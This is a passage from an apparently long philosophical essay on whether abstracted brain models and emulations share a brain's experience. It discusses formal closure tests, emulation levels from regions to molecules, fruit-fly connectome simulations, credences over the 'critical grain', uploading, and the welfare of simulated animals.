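Whole regions are much less promising. Suppose a person presses a button with the left hand on seeing a horizontal bar and with the right hand on seeing a vertical one. The two bars could produce the same average activity in the visual cortex by exciting different sets of neurons there to the same degree. Half a second later, activity in the left and right motor areas depends on which bar appeared. If the averages in every other region were also the same when the bar appeared, the same region-level state led to different later states. Averages over much smaller patches could avoid this problem, because nearby neurons in the human visual cortex tend to prefer similar orientations.

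### Formal tests for closure

Several groups have turned closure into something we can measure. Rosas and colleagues define three versions. A level has informational closure if its own past predicts its future as well as the full past of the finer level does. For the other two, they build automata from predictions:

1. Group together all the pasts of the fine system that make the same predictions about its future. The groups are the states of the fine machine, the simplest automaton that reproduces the fine system's statistics.
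2. Do the same using only the coarse level's past and future, which gives the coarse machine.
3. Group the pasts of the fine system by what they predict about the coarse future, which gives the mixed machine.
4. The level has causal closure if the mixed machine and the coarse machine are the same, so that no fine detail that matters to the coarse future is missing from the coarse past.
5. The level has computational closure if merging states of the fine machine yields the coarse machine.

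Informational and causal closure are provably equivalent. When each state of the fine system determines a single state of the coarse level, either one implies computational closure, but computational closure does not imply either of them.

These tests allow predictions from a level's own past, which our definition of a coarser image does not. In the three-cell machine, the previous x and the previous input determine the next x, so also knowing y doesn't help predict it. If we treat the inputs as known, x alone passes the test for informational closure, though x is not a coarser image of the machine. The coarse machine that step 2 constructs has four states, one for each combination of x and y. So when a series of firing rates passes such a test, the brain's coarser automaton may need many more states than there are rates.

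Some trivial levels also pass the tests. If part of a system is pure noise, independent of everything else, it has informational closure, since no finer detail helps predict it. Rosas and colleagues deal with this by looking at the coarse machine, which has a single state for pure noise.

Lionel Barnett and Seth proposed a related test, called dynamical independence, whose result is a matter of degree rather than a yes or no. It measures how much the fine system's past improves predictions of the coarse level, beyond what the coarse level's own past provides. If there is no improvement, the coarse level is dynamically independent. A computer can search many possible coarse levels for the one with the smallest improvement.

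Milinkovic, Barnett and colleagues (2025) ran this search in *Capturing the emergent dynamical structure in biophysical neural models*. Their model has five connected brain regions, each described by equations for the average activity of 150 excitatory and 50 inhibitory neurons. They ran 400 simulations, one for each combination of 20 connection strengths and 20 noise levels. In each, they searched for the most independent level made of two or three weighted sums of the five regions' signals.

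The coarse levels depended most on the finer one when connection strength and noise were in balance, so that regions influenced one another without acting in unison. Other measures of brain complexity, which researchers have used as markers of consciousness, also peak in this state. When Milinkovic and colleagues removed the connections, the dependence dropped almost to zero, simply because any two unconnected regions are independent of the other three. Low dependence therefore doesn't by itself show that a level is interesting.

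The model is weak evidence that the brain states most like conscious ones are those whose coarser levels leak the most, because it has only five regions and the search covered only weighted sums. The finest level in the study was already an average over neurons, so the results cannot show whether regions are closed relative to neurons. In a separate test on artificial data with nine signals, the search reached exact independence only for levels with two and six variables. Milinkovic and colleagues conclude that perfect independence is nearly impossible even in simple systems, so we have to decide how much leakage to tolerate.

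Such tests are also hard to apply to real brains. Rosas and colleagues say that these machines are difficult to estimate for large systems because they can have very many states. According to *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025), an EEG electrode on the scalp may pick up a mixture of signals from several places, so it is hard to tell whether its recordings belong to a fine level or a coarse one. Testing whether a level is closed relative to such a mixture therefore gives little evidence about whether it is closed relative to neurons.

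Recordings of spontaneous activity also don't capture most of what implementation requires, because a level could look closed in the states the brain enters during the recording but depend on finer detail in others. Rosas and colleagues accept that closure, as they define it, guarantees the effects of interventions only if we observe the whole system.

Other methods find useful coarse descriptions without testing for closure. *Coarse-graining dynamics to maximize irreversibility* (Yu, 2025) presents one that merges states to preserve as much as possible of the difference between a process and the same process run backward. Yu applied it to neural recordings, among other data. A description can preserve this difference well even when its dynamics depend on the detail it leaves out.

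### Whether brains come in layers

Engineers guarantee closure in a working computer by building circuits in which small variations in voltage never change a bit, so a program can ignore those variations. Seth argues that we should not expect the same of brains, because nothing in evolution required the levels to stay separate. Once a useful effect depends on some detail of a cell's chemistry, later adaptations come to rely on that detail, and the levels become interdependent. He concludes that closure "may be partially or wholly absent in biological systems".

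His most striking example comes from electronics. Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure programmable chips, selecting the configurations that performed best. Some of the selected configurations relied on where their components lay relative to the chip's power supply, and others worked only near the room temperature at which they had evolved. An engineer would have prevented these physical details from affecting the circuit. Since natural selection also favors whatever works, brains may depend on similar incidental details.

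In *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, Borjan Milinkovic and the neuroscientist Jaan Aru take a stronger position, which they call biological computationalism. They hold that brains compute, but that the computations that support consciousness depend on the physical and energetic properties of living tissue. Brains run on a tight energy budget, and on this view they save energy by spreading one computation over several scales at once. Dendrites and electric fields take part in the computation, and much of it uses continuous quantities. If they are right, a description of the brain at the level of spikes would leave out part of the computation.

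The energy argument is partly convincing. Keeping digital layers separate requires constant correction of small errors, which uses power, and Seth makes a similar point. But this shows only that exact separation would take a lot of energy. A brain might keep its levels approximately separate, with finer detail affecting the coarser level a little, and still do most of its processing at the coarser level.

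Rosas and colleagues suggest that evolution might favor closed levels because they provide variables that an animal can control by large-scale actions alone. An animal can heat a glass of water, for example, but it can hardly change the path of one chosen molecule. Brains also keep working while their proteins break down and are replaced, and while a fever changes the speed of every chemical reaction. A system whose behavior depended on every molecular detail would not be so robust. This robustness does not show that any particular level is closed, since a brain could compensate for such changes by means that cross levels.

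Ma and Kanai defend neural-level abstraction on different grounds. Cognitive scientists routinely treat neurons as mathematical functions, and Ma and Kanai think this is legitimate as long as the description fits how the system responds to interventions. They object only to abstractions that no longer reflect the system's causal organization. A heart can be accurately described as a pump, an endocrine organ or an electrical oscillator, and none of these descriptions is an invention just because the others are also accurate.

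The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Seth treats closure as something to measure, and Ma and Kanai would have to give up a neural-level description if interventions showed that it left out something that mattered. The evidence so far fits a view between the two. A description with only spikes or only regional averages is probably not closed, but one that adds slower chemical variables to the spikes may be nearly closed. No experiment described here has tested that combined description.

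### A closed level need not be the critical grain

If researchers found a nearly closed level of spikes and slow chemistry, it would be a coarser image of the brain's more detailed automaton, so the coarse-graining claim would apply to it. But closed levels are too common for closure to single out the one that fixes experience. The levels that pass the tests of Rosas and colleagues form a hierarchy that always ends in a level with only one state, and anyone who treated closure as sufficient would have to explain why that level is not the critical grain. Ma and Kanai mention nontrivial closure as one of several further conditions that a theory of consciousness might impose, and say that this condition would need its own defense.

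Experience might also depend on detail that a closed level leaves out. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* attributes to Ned Block, among others, the view that consciousness may require specific biological mechanisms beneath the level of computation. A closed level would not be evidence against this view, and it would make the view harder to test. If the level covers everything that produces a person's reports, two brains in the same state at that level are equally likely to give any particular report, whatever their finer differences, so no experiment that relies on reports could detect an effect of those differences on experience.

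A functionalist can use a closed coarser level to defend the fading qualia argument. That argument assumes, without evidence, that a person's judgments do not depend on the finer detail inside neurons. If a closed level determined those judgments, that would be evidence for this assumption.

A leak doesn't show that the missing detail contributes to experience either. Suppose the level of spikes is not closed because nitric oxide from one neuron changes when its neighbors fire. The gas might matter to experience only by changing those spikes. A machine could then implement the richer level without containing any nitric oxide, by storing the gas's concentration at each place as a number and updating it by the right rule.

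## What follows for abstracted brain models

Every working model of a brain leaves something out. Whether the model shares the brain's experience depends on whether it omits anything that the critical grain includes. Nobody knows the critical grain of any brain, but for each candidate grain we can work out which models would share the brain's experience and how close existing models come to doing so.

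### Regions, neurons, compartments and molecules

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to scan a particular brain in detail and run a software model that behaves as the brain did. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) say that a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces its internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of description. In their strict version, the emulation follows the same transition rule as the original once we match their states one to one. An emulation therefore implements the same automaton as the brain at the chosen level, but it need not implement anything finer.

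They list eleven levels, adapted from a scheme that John Fiala presented at a 2007 workshop in Oxford. Leaving out the first (classic AI) and the last (quantum interactions), we can group the rest into five kinds of model:

| Model | What its state lists | What it merges away | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region-level | the average activity of each brain region | how activity is spread within a region | 2 |
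| Population | the average activity of each small group of neurons | which members of a group fire, and exactly when | 3 |
| Spiking point-neuron | each neuron's firing state and the state of its synapses | where on the neuron a signal arrives, and its ion channels | 4 |
| Multi-compartment | voltages, currents and concentrations in each stretch of each neuron | which individual channels are open, and most proteins | 5–6 |
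| Molecular | the amounts, states or positions of proteins and other molecules | quantum interactions | 7–10 |

Even moving from individual spikes to population activity merges many distinct states. A model that records only that 100 of a group's 1,000 neurons are firing represents about 10¹⁴⁰ different firing patterns as one state.

In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought emulation would need levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought early emulations might need levels 8 or 9. But the poll was about what an emulation needs in order to work. Sandberg and Bostrom list "mind emulation", which produces the same kind of subjective states as the original brain, as a separate criterion of success and set it aside as too hard to examine.

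In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Randal A Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), Koene objects that the Oxford work concentrates on mapping structure and doesn't address system identification, the problem of working out how an unknown system operates. Koene considers this problem fundamental to the question of detail. The objection applies equally to consciousness, because a wiring diagram lists components and connections, but specifying an automaton also requires a rule for each component.

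Modelers of the human brain mostly work at the level of regions. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* explains that hemisphere-scale spiking models are much harder to interpret and to fit to individual people. Whole-brain spiking models exist for the fruit fly. Multi-compartment models cover smaller systems, such as a patch of rat cortex and the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. The worm model reproduces one kind of behavior and is not a complete copy. Nobody has a molecular model of a whole brain.

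### Coarse models and inaccurate ones

A model can be coarse and still accurate about everything it represents. Existing fly models are both coarse and inaccurate, and the two faults have different consequences.

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* places 172,433 model neurons in a simulated fly body and has the fly look for sources of odor among walls. The fly reached 95 percent of them. When the researchers shuffled which neurons connected to which, keeping the number and sign of each neuron's connections, it reached 18 percent. When they replayed the original fly's leg commands with its senses switched off, it reached 2 percent. The behavior therefore depends on the real wiring and on responding to inputs as they arrive, which a recording can't do.

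Other tests went less well. Of 15 pathways whose role in the animal is known, seven behaved as expected. In the model, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump did not activate the motor neuron it should, because the two also communicate through an electrical synapse, which the wiring diagram leaves out. When the researchers added a connection to stand for that synapse, the pathway worked. Odors activated 68 percent of the model's Kenyon cells, neurons involved in learning about smells, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a living fly. Another neuron inhibits the Kenyon cells in a living fly but excites them in the model, because software misidentified its transmitter.

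A model that merges states through a closed partition loses detail but still goes to the correct next state at its own level. The fly model often goes to the wrong one, so it implements neither the fly's automaton nor a coarser image of it. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, similarly distinguish the minimum detail a model needs to count as an emulation from how faithfully it matches the brain. They also say that researchers don't yet know which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

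Training a model makes the comparison harder. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the fly's wiring into a controller that learns to move a simulated body. In September 2026, after the release of a new fly connectome, people posted videos of fly brains apparently playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that one model's performance in a rhythm game depended on heavy training on a single song, and that the model made little use of its visual input. Other projects put a flexible trained network on top of the connectome. Such training changes the model's rules until the behavior looks right, so good behavior is little evidence that the model's internal transitions match the fly's.

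### Which models would qualify

Suppose that researchers had an accurate model at each level. Working out which of them share the brain's experience requires four assumptions:

1. Organizational invariance is true, and some automaton that the brain implements is sufficient for its experience.
2. No grain excludes the others, so a system can have an experience at one grain whatever happens at finer or coarser ones.
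3. Each model is a true image of the next more detailed one, with separate components drawing on separate parts, and there is a single critical grain among them.
4. The machine that runs the model really implements it, in a state that corresponds to the brain's.

Any system that implements a refinement of a sufficient automaton also has the experience, so each model has it if its level is at least as fine as the critical grain. The last column of the table covers an example without the second assumption, in which the critical grain is the one with the most integrated information in the brain. In that case, a model could lack the experience even though it has all the required detail.

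| Critical grain | Models that share the brain's experience | How one could fail under exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Populations | population, spiking, compartment, molecular | single neurons have more integrated information than populations in a spiking model |
| Spikes | spiking, compartment, molecular | compartments have more than whole neurons in a compartment model |
| Compartments | compartment, molecular | single proteins have more than compartments in a molecular model |
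| Molecules | molecular | whole neurons have more than molecules in a molecular model |

Region-level models don't appear in any row, because none of these candidates puts the critical grain as high as whole regions.

Under exclusion, adding detail to a model can remove the experience, as with the nation whose citizens act as neurons. If spikes are the critical grain, a physical network with one simple circuit for each neuron might have the experience while a network with a circuit for each compartment did not. The column assumes physical networks like these. If the models ran on a conventional computer, integrated information theory would imply that none of them had the experience, as in its analysis of the computer that simulates four gates.

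### Dividing confidence among the grains

Someone who is unsure about the critical grain can still compare the models. Suppose that, given the four assumptions, they have a credence of 0.2 that the critical grain is populations, 0.4 that it is spikes, 0.3 that it is compartments and 0.1 that it is molecules. These numbers are invented, and nothing in neuroscience supports them over many others. The probability that a model qualifies is the sum of the credences for its own level and every coarser one:

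| Model | Sum | Probability of sharing the brain's experience |
|---|---|---|
| Region-level | none | 0 |
| Population | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Spiking | 0.2 + 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Multi-compartment | 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Molecular | 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 | 1 |

All of these probabilities are conditional on the four assumptions, so the last figure doesn't mean that a molecular model is certain to be conscious. If our reasoner gives the assumptions a 0.5 chance of holding, the probability drops to 0.3 for the spiking model, 0.45 for the compartment model and 0.5 for the molecular model. These lower figures leave out any chance that a model shares the experience even though the assumptions fail.

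The statistical model of Chandaria and colleagues extends this method. It multiplies the credence in each level by the probability that the system has the relevant organization at that level, and adds up the results.

The simple sum always favors more detail, but a more detailed model can be harder to get right because it has more parameters to measure. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that such models often have too many free parameters, and Zanichelli and colleagues add that recordings of a brain's activity often can't determine a model's parameters uniquely. Suppose the chance of getting the critical grain right is 0.9 for the spiking model but only 0.5 for the compartment model. Their probabilities then become 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the spiking model is the better choice.

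Real models also don't form a neat series from coarse to fine. Most still leave out neuromodulators such as dopamine, including some that represent the branches of each neuron. Suppose the critical grain consisted of spikes and the concentration of dopamine in each small volume of the brain. A compartment model without dopamine would have far more detail than the critical grain in one respect and too little in another, so it would be neither a refinement nor a coarse-graining of the right automaton. If we moved 0.1 of the credence in spikes to this possibility, the spiking model would fall from 0.6 to 0.5 and the compartment model without dopamine from 0.9 to 0.8. Adding a few slow chemical variables to a spiking model could then help as much as adding thousands of compartments.

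### Whether software has the model's components

Most emulations would run as software. An ordinary computer stores each simulated neuron's state as numbers in memory, and its processors update those numbers in turn. Chalmers requires a separate physical region for each component, but not a separate circuit to do each update. A program that kept each neuron's numbers in a fixed place in memory would meet this requirement, as long as we treat the program and the clock as background conditions and look at the memory only after each complete update.

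Many computers use virtual memory, in which the operating system puts data wherever there is room and records the locations in a table of pointers. Suppose a computer runs the three-cell machine using four memory slots, A to D. It first keeps x in A, y in B and z in C. Later the system copies y to D, changes y's pointer and uses B for something else. The program still works, but y has no fixed region. If we counted the whole memory and the pointers as y's region, then x, y and z would all have the same region.

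Chalmers's two-stage definition of implementation, which he suggested for such cases, would apply here as follows:

1. The computer implements a larger CSA in the ordinary way. This CSA has a component for each memory slot and each pointer, all of which have fixed regions.
2. The larger CSA stands in a suitable mathematical relation to the original one. For example, y's value is the content of whichever slot y's pointer currently names.

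The second stage involves no physical questions, because it relates one abstract machine to another. But it needs a relation that allows pointers without allowing everything. A natural candidate requires that, while the pointers stay fixed, each cell has its own slot that determines its value. It also requires that, for every setting of the pointers, every combination of cell values is possible and leads to the correct next values.

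The first condition excludes describing a device that has registers for x and y in terms of x and the parity of x and y, since the parity depends on both registers. The second excludes a trick with the rotary switch. Suppose we attach six slots to the switch, two for each cell, one permanently holding 0 and the other 1. We then call the switch's position a "pointer table" that selects one slot for each cell. Each cell now has its own slot at any given position, but the switch alone determines what happens next. If we changed a slot's contents, the switch would still move to the same next position, which would usually be wrong for the new values.

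Data compression causes a further problem. To save memory, a program might store one copy of a number that is the same for several neurons, and make a second copy only when the neurons begin to differ. Two neurons would then sometimes share a memory slot, which violates the first condition. A more flexible relation might allow this, but nobody has shown exactly how flexible it should be.

It would be strange if a person's experience depended on such details. If an engineer turned off virtual memory or compression, every simulated neuron would keep the same value and respond to the others in the same way. This gives functionalists a good reason to look for a looser definition, but it doesn't prove that one exists. A machine with a permanent circuit for each neuron avoids the problem.

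Kanai and Ma hold that implementing a computation is not enough. In external simulation, an observer interprets one system's states as standing for another's, as we do when we read numbers in a climate model as wind speeds. Implementation also requires the systems' transitions to match across the relevant inputs and disturbances. Intrinsic realization further requires the matching states to be real distinctions in the system's own workings. A stored voltage seems to be such a distinction, since changing it changes what the computer does next, however anyone interprets it. Whether the same is true of a whole simulated brain depends on which interventions count as acting on the computer's own parts.

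### No guarantee and no experience

Suppose that an accurate spiking model runs on suitable hardware, but the critical grain turns out to be compartments. Implementing the spike-level automaton then doesn't guarantee the brain's experience, though the model could still have some experience.

Suppose the severity of a headache depends on events in the branches of certain neurons, which the spiking model merges. A brain with a mild headache and a brain with a severe one then correspond to the same state of the model. If that state determines what the model feels, the model can match at most one of the two brains. It might have a moderate headache, an experience unlike any human one, or no experience. We can't tell from the merging alone what the model feels, if anything. If the spike level has its own dynamics, both people would describe their headaches in the same words, so anyone who accepts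 the fading qualia argument will doubt that such a case is possible.

The model might also keep a less specific part of the experience, such as having a headache of some strength, or its organization might be sufficient for an experience human brains never have. We accept that other animals could be conscious without sharing our neuronal organization, so failing to match a human brain can't by itself show that a system is unconscious.

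Organizational invariance gives only a sufficient condition for consciousness, so it can't show that an abstracted brain model has no experience. That conclusion requires a necessary condition, such as the ones in integrated information theory or the view that consciousness needs a living body. Someone who holds one of these views can deny that the model is conscious on that basis, but the missing detail matters only if the theory implies that it does.

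In *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, McClelland (2024) argues that we can't justify a verdict either way on whether sophisticated AI is conscious. What we know about consciousness comes from studying organisms. Even if we found that a certain kind of information processing always accompanies experience in people and animals, we wouldn't know whether the processing is enough by itself or also needs a living body. To know that, we would need a deep explanation of why the processing produces experience, and nobody has one. McClelland's main argument concerns AI that works on the same principles as current systems, but he raises the same question about emulations of worms and fly larvae.

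His argument is a good reason to doubt that evidence from brains alone could establish organizational invariance. But the fading qualia argument supports invariance in another way, by asking whether a rational person could be badly wrong about their own experience. Someone who finds it persuasive has a reason to think an accurate emulation of a conscious brain would be conscious, even without knowing why brains are conscious. The argument doesn't help with a model that doesn't match any conscious organism's organization, and McClelland's agnosticism is much harder to avoid in that case.

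### Uploading

People who want to survive by uploading need a conscious model that continues their own experience, or something close enough to it. Sandberg and Bostrom further distinguish whether an emulation has the same kind of experience as the original brain from whether it is the same person. Knowing the critical grain doesn't settle the second question.

Losing a guarantee is serious for uploading because the current methods for mapping every synapse destroy the brain, so a person who chose too coarse a model could not go back. With the invented credences above, moving from a spiking model to an equally accurate compartment model raises the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9. Most people would pay a lot for that. If exclusion is true, though, the extra detail might do harm, and hardware design might matter more than the model's detail.

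Behavioral tests can expose a system that only imitates a person. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the person's style but would probably invent a childhood memory if asked about one the diary didn't mention. A true emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. But such questions can't distinguish two accurate emulations at different levels of detail if the coarser one already determines everything the person would say.

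Coarse-graining matters most after the upload. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that early emulations may need more detail than later ones, because nobody will yet know which details are necessary. Once an emulation worked, its operators could coarse-grain it by removing details one at a time, keeping the changes that made no difference to behavior, and so save on computing costs. The fading qualia argument supports such removals only until they start to affect the person's judgments, and the emulation would go on saying that it felt fine whether or not they had passed that point. A cautious person might therefore ask for a limit on how far anyone could simplify their emulation, and for a full copy of the original scan.

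### Simulated animals

Simulated animals raise a different risk. Someone hoping to upload should worry that a coarse model might not have their experience, while someone experimenting on a model should worry that it might have some experience, particularly a painful one. If a model doesn't match the original brain, that is a good reason not to trust it with a person's survival, but it doesn't make it acceptable to do anything we like to the model.

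Some people who saw videos of virtual flies worried that users were torturing them. Mineault replies that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains aren't conscious. The first claim is well supported, since a wiring diagram leaves out the exact strength of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron, and many of the videos depended on training. The second claim needs more support, because the flaws in these models keep us from inferring the model's experience from the fly's, even if flies have experiences, but don't rule out that the models have some.

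Still, a low probability that the model has experiences is reasonable. Without a match to the fly, the connectome gives us little more reason to attribute experience to the model than to any other artificial network of similar size and complexity. Behavior adds little evidence. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, weakening certain synapses by a rule based on dopamine signals made the simulated fly turn away from an odor it had previously approached. A few lines of code could produce the same turn in a robot with two sensors and a pair of wheels.

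The case for caution becomes stronger as models become more accurate. An accurate spiking model of a mouse would match, at one of the candidate grains, an animal that most researchers take to be conscious. Given the invented credences and the four assumptions, the model would have a 0.6 chance of feeling what the mouse feels. An experimenter who would need a good reason to hurt the mouse would therefore need a fairly good reason to put the model in the corresponding state. The remaining 0.4 includes cases in which the model has a different experience, which might also be unpleasant.

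The number of simulations can matter as much as how detailed they are. *FPGAFly* (2026) runs a fly connectome of about 166,700 neurons on a single reprogrammable chip, so it may soon be easy to simulate very many flies at once. If each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of involving pain, a million runs would involve as much expected pain as a thousand animals that certainly felt it, assuming the pain was equally bad. Replacing live animals with simulated ones could still greatly reduce suffering, but only if researchers don't run so many simulations that the expected suffering in them exceeds the suffering they prevent.

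Wrongly treating models as conscious could also do harm by diverting resources from people and animals who can certainly suffer, as Chandaria and colleagues note. McClelland thinks that the morally important question is whether a system has experiences that feel good or bad, and that we can know enough about this to guide decisions while remaining agnostic about consciousness in general. For simulated animals, this suggests simple precautions that don't depend on settling the critical grain. Researchers could avoid running states that correspond to severe pain when a milder state would answer the question, stop a simulation once they have the data, and save the most detailed and accurate models for experiments that need them.
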